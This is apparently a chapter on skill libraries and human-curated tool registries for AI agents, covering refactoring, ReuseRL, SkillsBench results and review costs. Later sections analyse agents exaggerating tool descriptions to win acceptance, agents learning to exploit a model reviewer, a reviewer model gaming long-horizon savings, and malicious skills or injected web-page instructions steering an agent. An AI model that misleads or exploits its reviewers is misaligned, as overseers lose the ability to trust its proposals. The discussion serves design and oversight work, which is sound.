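The shortest program is often hard to read. Kovačič and colleagues mention Perl golf, in which players write the shortest Perl program for a job, with famously incomprehensible results. Their measure avoids some of this because it depends on how predictable each token is as well as on how many there are. Eight tokens that each had a 1-in-16 chance take 8 × 4 = 32 bits, while twenty tokens that each had an even chance take only 20. A longer program can therefore take fewer bits if it uses familiar names and ordinary patterns.

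They compared three targets for choosing among rewrites: description length, token count and cyclomatic complexity. Choosing by description length also reduced the other two, but choosing by either of the others did not reduce description length as well. Four people then chose between two correct rewrites in each of 19 cases. Their choices agreed best with description length, though token count was also a reasonable guide.

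This is weak evidence about which code is easiest to extend. The judges were co-authors of the paper, although they didn't know the scores, and their instructions told them to favour functions that other programs could reuse. They read the code but didn't try to build on it. Kovačič and colleagues acknowledge that more compressed code may not be more reusable. As in the polygon example, a general function can be longer than a narrow one on every program written so far.

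### Charging the agent for unusual behaviour

A developer can also put description length into the agent's reward. ReuseRL, a penalty that Xu and colleagues added to GRPO, treats the agent's actions as the text to compress. Handwritten rules give each action one of a few labels. ALFWorld's household tasks use five, and an attempt to clean a ladle and put it on a countertop becomes *explore, explore, take, transport, transform, transport, deliver*.

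At each training step, the method searches the successful attempts for labels that often occur together and adds them to a dictionary of phrases, up to four labels long, whenever this lowers the total description length. It then penalizes each successful attempt by the fewest phrases needed to cover it, divided by the step limit. If the dictionary contains *explore, take* and *transport, transform, transport, deliver*, the ladle attempt needs three phrases instead of seven. With a limit of 50 steps, the agent loses 0.06 of its reward of 1 instead of 0.14. Failed attempts aren't penalized, but an agent can't gain by failing because they earn no reward.

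Xu and colleagues compared this with plain GRPO and with a penalty for every step, which amounts to a dictionary of single labels. The other two environments were a cooking game and Countdown, in which the agent combines numbers to reach a target. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings | Cooking | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
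| GRPO | 84.3 | 79.9 | 75.0 | 68.5 |
| GRPO, charge per step | 96.4 | 91.8 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| GRPO, charge per phrase | 97.1 | 93.3 | 81.7 | 80.4 |

On ALFWorld, nearly all the gain came from shorter attempts. The phrase charge beat the step charge by one scene out of 140 in familiar settings and two out of 134 in new ones. The difference between the two charges is clearer in the cooking game. Some ingredients there are already cooked, but the cookbook still lists cooking as a step, and cooking them again burns them. Burnt food accounted for 74% of failures under the step charge, 21% under plain GRPO and 3% under the phrase charge.

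The labels also have to be meaningful. When Xu and colleagues assigned them at random in Countdown, success fell to 75.2%, lower than with the step charge. Their main models had at most 1.7 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the phrase charge led the step charge by only one point, 87.1% to 86.1%.

ReuseRL stores no functions, so what the agent learns stays in its weights. Its penalty also favours routines that are already common. An attempt that discovers a better routine receives nearly the full penalty until enough other successes contain that routine, which discourages investment in new ones. Something like this seems to have happened in the cooking game, where easy recipes came to dominate the method's store of recent successes. Without the store, success on hard recipes rose from 9.0% to 18.5%.

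### When future tasks differ from past ones

A library built from old solutions helps only if new tasks resemble the old ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested ReGAL on crafting tasks whose target objects had never appeared in training. CodeLlama-13B solved 11.4% with the library and 7.8% without it, a difference of about three tasks out of 76. Deleting the functions that did badly on a small sample of 20 tasks with other new objects raised success to 14.9%, and another full round of refactoring on those tasks raised it to 17.2%.

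Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, compared refactoring with how people choose what to save. Sixty people rebuilt a series of grid patterns from simple shapes and could store any intermediate pattern as a helper for later. For half of them, each pattern extended an earlier one, and both compressing past solutions and people's own choices worked well. For the other half, the patterns came in groups of four that combined one hidden shape with something else in four different ways. There, people's helpers shortened the solutions to the whole series more than helpers chosen by compressing past solutions, and nearly as much as the best choice in hindsight. Helpers written by GPT-5.2 also did worse than people's, even when it had the full history of tasks.

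The researchers designed the second series so that choosing helpers by compressing past solutions would fail, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in ordinary work. They also scored the helpers that participants saved most often, which removes individual mistakes. Still, the result shows that refactoring doesn't account for future tasks. Hernandez Cano and colleagues define the better rule as choosing the helpers that save the most, on average, over past and future solutions. They don't build a system that follows this rule because it would need a forecast of the coming tasks, and refactoring was attractive partly because it didn't need one.

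### When a rewrite breaks something

Refactoring is safe only if tests catch rewrites that change a program's behaviour. The contest problems used for Librarian have about ten tests each, and behaviour that no test covers can change unnoticed. The method also compares only the share of tests passed, so it accepts a rewrite that breaks one test and fixes another.

A bug in a shared function can also break all thirty programs that use it, whereas a bug in one of thirty separate copies breaks only one program. After coding agents refactored collections of projects, the pass rate for two collections fell from 100% to zero, the score that Kovačič and colleagues gave to any library that crashed or contained a syntax error. Such failures are easy to notice, but a human reviewer may be the only protection against a shared function that runs without errors and gives slightly wrong answers.

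Checking is harder for robots because there are no unit tests for a movement. *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026) accepts a new shared routine only if it shortens the description by a set amount and keeps the robot's expected reward within 0.05 over 32 trial runs. Those runs use a learned model of the environment, which also helped propose which behaviours were equivalent, so an error in the model could affect both the proposal and the check.

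### When to stop and refactor

Someone also has to decide when to pause, because waiting gives the process more solutions to compare but leaves the agent repeating work. Suppose a round of refactoring costs 200,000 tokens, and each task solved since the last round adds another 40 tokens of waste to every task after it. If a round takes place every k tasks, the average cost per task is

200,000/k + 20k

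Token use is lowest with refactoring every 100 tasks (k = 100), at 4,000 tokens, compared with 8,500 for refactoring every 25 or every 400 tasks. The waste stops growing once new tasks mostly repeat old ones, so the best interval lengthens as the library matures.

Existing systems mostly refactor on a fixed schedule. DreamCoder refactors in every cycle, and ReGAL revises its helpers after a set number of batches. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), which trains web agents, tidies its library every two rounds. If two skills almost always leave the website in the same state on a sample of tasks, it keeps the shorter one and makes the other's name an alias for it, so older code doesn't have to change. It repeats this and similar steps until the description length stops falling.

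## Tool registries curated by people

A *tool registry* is a skill library in which a human reviewer outside the task admits, versions and withdraws entries. A refactoring process keeps a function because it shortens past solutions, and sometimes only a person would notice that the function is slightly wrong or about to become useless.

Suppose an agent has just finished Jay's Spotify task and the harness has recorded its score. The harness then prompts the agent to submit any code worth keeping, and the agent submits `spotify_login` with a short description and the record of the run in which it worked. A reviewer reads the code, tries it on two other users' accounts, and sees that almost the same steps would log in to Venmo. She adds the app's name as an argument, writes a test and publishes `app_login`, version 1.0. Later agents can read and call the function but cannot change it. If Venmo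 adds a second login step, calls to the function start to fail, and the reviewer publishes version 1.1 or withdraws the entry.

An agent can still copy an entry into its working files and adapt it, but the copy disappears when the task ends unless the agent proposes it as a new version. Each agent is therefore scored on only one task and has no model of what later tasks will require. The reviewers invest in those later tasks, and what the system learns accumulates in the registry.

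### Drexler's services and Anthropic's skills

The idea of keeping development apart from use comes largely from Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI could consist of many services for bounded tasks, including developing new services, rather than a single agent that improves itself. A translation system, for example, doesn't need to be able to develop translation systems. Its developers can spend far more time and computing power on improving it than it could spend on improving itself during each use. Because the system stays the same between releases, they can also test it thoroughly before each one.

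One of Drexler's examples, an outline of an AI system for engineering design, comes close to a registry. The system would generate candidate designs, test them, and store new ones in a shared library that later projects can build on. However, he doesn't describe agents that propose tools to human reviewers, and his case for the separation is conceptual, not experimental.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (October 2025) introduced the Agent Skills format, the nearest thing in current practice to a tool registry curated by people. One of Anthropic's own skills gives its model Claude instructions and code for filling in PDF forms. The skill's main file points to a second file about forms, which Claude reads only when filling in a form, and to a Python script that lists the form's fields. Claude can run the script without loading either the script or the PDF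 into its context window.

Anthropic recommends that people first run their agents on representative tasks, see where they struggle, and write skills for those gaps. People can also ask Claude to draft a skill from its successful approaches and common mistakes, then decide whether to use it. A skill is an ordinary folder, so the format doesn't stop an agent from editing it, and the harness has to enforce read-only access. Anthropic hoped that agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

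Public collections of skills have grown quickly. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about 2 million entries across GitHub, online marketplaces and partner companies, compared with 37,000 in January 2026, though skills that appear in more than one of these sources are counted more than once. The skills they scored for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples averaged 6.2 out of 12. This low average suggests that many entries had little of the review that a curated registry depends on.

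### Do the agents stay myopic?

Tool registries curated by people are usually said to provide the benefits of a growing library while the agents stay myopic, but this is true of the agents' training only under certain conditions.

An agent's reward must not depend on what happens to the functions it proposes. If reviewers accept a function and it saves 500 agents some work, the agent that wrote it should get the same reward as if they had rejected it.

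The registry also has to stay frozen during a training run. If an agent could use functions from its earlier attempts, they would raise its later scores. GRPO would cancel most of this gain, but other algorithms, or selection between model versions, could still reward it, as Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest. A developer who compares versions should therefore test them all with the same copy of the registry.

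Finally, reviewers should judge the tool without considering its author. If they trust a model more after it has submitted several good functions, a careful proposal now would make its later ones easier to get accepted. If developers also used acceptance rates to help decide which model to keep, they would be selecting for a good reputation, which takes many tasks to build. Hiding the author's name helps, though reviewers may come to recognise a model's style.

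These training conditions don't guarantee a myopic agent. A model trained on a lot of human code may put effort into a proposal without being rewarded for it, especially if prompted to write one. A developer could check whether this affects the agent's work by giving it the same tasks with the registry open to proposals and with it closed. If the agent completes fewer tasks when the registry is open, it may be giving up some of its current score to write better tools.

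The same conditions also remove any incentive to propose good tools. Asking for the proposal after the task, as SkillRise does with its notes, at least keeps it from hurting performance on that task. But GRPO rewards each attempt as a whole, so it would reinforce even a poor proposal whenever the task went well. The trainer can leave the proposal text out of the update, but then the quality of the proposals depends on what the model learned elsewhere, such as from examples of good proposals.

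### Paying for accepted proposals

A developer who is unhappy with the agent's proposals may decide to reward the accepted ones. Suppose that writing a general function during a task lowers the expected score by 0.05, as in the earlier example, and acceptance earns a bonus of 0.2. Training then encourages the agent to write any function with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The bonus makes the current score reflect a function's value in later tasks, but only as reviewers estimate it.

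The agent's effective horizon is therefore only as long as the reviewers can foresee. If they know only what work is coming this quarter, they may give a tool for next year's tax returns a 10% chance of being used, and training will discourage it no matter how much it would save. They might give an impressive function that nobody will ever call a 60% chance, and training will encourage it. MONA's overseer has the same weakness. The bonus also keeps some of MONA's protection, because a function that would fool the checks on later tasks earns nothing unless it first gets past the reviewers. That protection weakens if the developer bases the bonus on actual use instead, for the same reason that outcome-based approval weakens MONA.

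If agents give up nothing by writing proposals after the task, any chance of acceptance makes a proposal worth submitting, and the reviewers would soon have more than they could read. A penalty of 0.05 for each rejection would discourage proposals with less than a one-in-five chance of acceptance.

An agent can also raise its chances by describing a tool misleadingly. Drexler discusses this problem for AI systems that give advice. A system that earns credit for the results of its advice gains by persuading people to follow it, since advice that nobody takes has no results. He suggests judging the advice by the results it would have *if* people followed it, which removes the gain from persuasion. In the case of a registry, suppose an agent could submit either of these two proposals:

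| Proposal | Gain if adopted | Chance of acceptance | Acceptance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate description, more useful tool | 0.09 | 50% | 0.045 |
| Exaggerated description, less useful tool | 0.06 | 90% | 0.054 |

Rewarding acceptance favours exaggerated proposals, and so does rewarding the eventual gain, because a rejected tool produces none. Rewarding the gain a tool would bring if adopted favours accurate proposals, but to measure that gain for a rejected tool, the trainer would still have to run it on some probe tasks. Drexler also warns that competition can bring the problem back, because popular systems may be the ones that tell people what they want to hear. Authors could face similar pressure in an open registry that ranks skills by downloads.

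### What curated skills add

Much of the case for human curation depends on SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks from areas such as natural science, finance and cybersecurity. Each task has one or more skills that contributors took from public repositories or wrote from their own expertise, so "curated" here means that people chose and checked the skills but did not necessarily write them all. Agents attempt each task three times with the skills and three times without, and automatic tests check whether they succeed.

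Across 18 combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. One task was to analyse hedge-fund holdings from official filings. No model could do it unaided, but 68.5% of attempts succeeded with a skill that explained how to find the filings and compare them across quarters. Agents seldom discover this kind of knowledge by writing code for a few similar tasks, so people can add it to a registry as well as judge what agents propose.

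Li and colleagues also tested skills that agents wrote for themselves, using three of the combinations. In one session, an agent received the task and instructions to write useful skills but not solve the task. The agent then attempted the task with those skills in a fresh session. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
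| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The table is weaker evidence against agents' proposals than it looks, because the agents wrote their skills before they had solved anything, whereas in a registry they would write after a success. Li and colleagues read a small sample of runs and found that in ten of the twelve by Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the self-written skills. Unread skills shouldn't lower scores by eleven points, so something else in the procedure probably did. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skills used up effort that the task needed.

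A few failures did come from the skills' content. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, one agent wrote in its skill that the scan was in millimetres and hard-coded a conversion. Both later attempts followed this instruction and gave a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against that assumption, which a reviewer with experience of such files might catch. This case is not clear-cut, though, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.

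The size of the loss has also varied between versions of the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier edition, with 86 tasks and seven setups, in which agents scored only 1.3 points lower with self-written skills than with none. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that only 79 of the present 87 tasks were in one earlier set and that some of those have changed, so results from different editions aren't directly comparable. SkillsBench also doesn't compare agents' drafts before and after human review, which is the comparison that matters most for a registry.

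The measured gain from curated skills probably overstates the gain in ordinary work. The maintainers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the skills came from the top quarter by quality, averaging 10.1 out of 12. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) add in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that some of the skills come close to giving the solution. For a task about flood days at river stations, one skill explains how to download the water levels, another gives the address of the flood thresholds, and a third has code for counting the days. Li and colleagues had screened for skills that leak answers, but their check looked for details such as file names and expected outputs, which these skills could avoid.

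Liu and colleagues tested less favourable conditions. They collected 34,198 public skills from two websites that list them and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks in several ways. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Curated, and the agent must load them | 55.4 | 38.5 |
| Curated, and the agent chooses whether to load them | 51.2 | 38.9 |
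| Agent searches the public collection, with the curated skills added | 40.1 | 33.5 |
| Agent searches the public collection alone | 38.4 | 19.8 |
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 |

Much of the benefit depended on people giving the agent the right skills. When the agent had to search for them, the best method returned only about two-thirds of the relevant skills in its top five results. With only the public collection, Claude kept a gain of three points and Kimi did slightly worse than with no skills. The benefit of a company's registry would probably fall between that of hand-picked skills and that of the public collection, since its reviewers know roughly what work is coming but can't prepare an entry for every task.

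Curation also involves keeping entries short and few. In SkillsBench, tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The longest skill documents added only 0.7 points, but that figure covers just five tasks. On 13 of the 87 tasks, curated skills lowered the average success rate, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues found that these skills typically required a single heavy procedure, with no simpler alternative. They recommend that each skill document include its expected resource use, when not to use it, and a less demanding way to do the job.

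### Turning documents into skills

*Anything2Skill* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automatically converts procedures that people have written down in manuals and guides into skills. The system splits each document into passages, and a model lists the procedures that each passage might contain. The model then writes up each procedure in a fixed format, with the steps, the conditions for using it and for not using it, the expected output, and the supporting text. If the passage doesn't support a procedure, the model should return nothing. When a new skill resembles an existing one, another model decides whether to add it, merge the two, revise the old one or discard the new one. Every skill has a version history and a status, such as *active*, *watchlist* or *retired*.

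Pan and colleagues tested the skills with GPT-5.4 mini on two command-line programs, the data tool qsv and GitHub's own client. They compared the skills with ordinary document retrieval, which gives the agent three relevant entries from the original documents for each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| What the agent received | qsv | GitHub client |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 81.6 | 64.7 |
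| Source documents | 95.4 | 76.5 |
| Skills | 92.0 | 82.3 |
| Both | 98.9 | 94.1 |

Skills and documents worked best together, but the tests seem to have been small. The percentages for the GitHub client match 11, 13, 14 and 16 successes out of 17, and those for qsv match a test of 87 tasks. If the tests were that size, adding skills to the documents led to three more solved tasks in each case. The checks on a new skill cover its format and source, but Pan and colleagues describe no step that runs it on a task before admission, so a skill could reproduce an error in the manual.

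A registry curated by people is the arrangement most clearly compatible with myopia, because the working agents add nothing to the library and so can't be rewarded for adding to it. However, it can't capture what agents learn while working, so proposals from agents are used for that.

### What a review costs

A half-hour review at $100 an hour costs $50. If the tool saves 40 cents per use, the review pays for itself after 125 uses. Half an hour is a realistic minimum, since every SkillsBench submission that passed the automatic checks had at least one review of that length. The maintainers accepted only 87 of 400 submissions, so spending half an hour on each of the 400 would have cost about $230 per accepted submission.

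| Case | Cost of review | Gain per use | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review, and the tool passes | $50 | $0.40 | 125 |
| 400 reviews for 87 accepted tools | $230 | $0.40 | 575 |
| Tool raises success from 20% to 80% on tasks worth $20 each | $50 | $12.00 | 5 |
| Query template that saves 0.43 cents | $50 | $0.0043 | about 11,600 |

The last row uses the cost of the most expensive model that Weber and Taneja tested and assumes the template makes each question free. Without human review, their templates broke even after at most 24 uses. Review costs far more than making a tool that yields only small savings, so it makes sense mainly for tools that many agents use or that make difficult tasks possible.

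Sharing matters a great deal because a shared tool accumulates uses faster. A person whose single agent uses a tool once a week would wait more than two years for the 125th use, while a company with 500 such agents would reach it within two days. Drexler makes the same point about supervision in general. If a new situation requires human advice only once and every agent then receives the answer, the human effort per agent falls in proportion to the number of agents.

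Reviewers can also become a bottleneck. If agents complete 1,000 tasks a day and propose a tool after one in twenty, reviewing the proposals at half an hour each takes 25 hours a day, more than three people's full-time work. At the peak of the growth in public skills, Li and colleagues dated 33,692 new skills to a single day in April 2026. Reviewing them at the same rate would have taken about 2,100 people eight hours. The true number of new skills is uncertain because the dates come from the last change to each repository. Overloaded reviewers may approve more, as they did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

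Agents can keep working with the existing registry while proposed tools await review, but a queue delays the savings from those tools. If a tool would be used 50 times a day, a ten-day wait forgoes $200, four times the cost of its review. Reviewers should therefore take the most valuable proposals first, and duplicates help identify them. If twelve agents that share no memory each submit a login function, the task is evidently common, and one review can replace twelve. An offline process can group such duplicates before anyone reads them.

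### Stale and unsafe entries

Tools need repeated review because the software around them changes. If a tool needs a $50 review every six months and saves 40 cents per use, it has to be used about 21 times a month to cover the reviews. A registry can reduce this cost by rerunning each entry's tests on a schedule and sending only the failures to a person. Tests won't catch a written instruction that describes last year's refund policy, so each entry also needs an owner and an expiry date. If the registry is frozen during training, a model that trains for months may learn habits that don't suit the current versions of the tools.

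An unsafe entry can do more damage than a stale one. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can create vulnerabilities or direct Claude to send data elsewhere, and recommends installing skills only from trusted sources. Before using a skill from a less trusted source, people should read all its files, paying particular attention to software dependencies and connections to outside networks. The written instructions need as much scrutiny as the code because an agent may act on both. Li and colleagues found that about 60% of the public skills they could download consisted of a single instruction file.

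A shared registry also increases the damage from each mistake, because one bad entry reaches every agent that loads it. A login function needs particular care because it handles passwords. Reviewers can limit the risk by giving each tool only the access it needs and by fixing the version agents use, so that an author can't replace a reviewed file later. Tools proposed by a company's own agents also need checking, because an agent that has read a hostile web page could inadvertently copy the page's instructions into a tool.

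### Programs as reviewers

Automated tests and models could do much of this work. SkillsBench already runs four automatic checks before a person sees a submission, including one for leaked answers, and Anything2Skill has a model decide what enters the library. If an automatic review cost 50 cents, a tool that saves 40 cents per use would recover that cost after two uses. Registries could then accept thousands of small tools that nobody would pay a person to review. But agents would have far more entries to search through, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, much of the benefit disappeared at the search step.

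Using a model as the reviewer would also change what the agents learn if acceptance earns a reward. An agent in training might submit thousands of proposals to the same model and learn which phrases or code styles it favours. Human reviewers have such weaknesses too, but they see fewer proposals and can discuss them with each other. In SMITH's training, the judge model's preferences probably caused a sharp rise in badly formatted tools within a few steps. Without a reward for acceptance, training doesn't push the agent to exploit the reviewer, so the first condition matters even more when the reviewer is a model.

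The reviewer might also acquire the long horizon. If developers train the reviewing model to maximise the registry's savings over a year, it could gain by admitting tools that make the savings look larger than they are or that make agents more dependent on the registry, even though the agents' own training would still be myopic. Drexler warned of a more general version of this risk, in which connected services develop unintended agent-like behaviour even if none of them resembles an agent, and he called for more study of how to avoid it.

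Splitting the review between programs and people would avoid some of these problems. Programs would check each tool's format, run its tests and try it on probe tasks, while people would decide which permissions it may have and whether the work it serves is likely to continue. A manager may know, for example, that the company is about to stop using Venmo, which tests can't reveal because they only sample tasks that someone has already written down.
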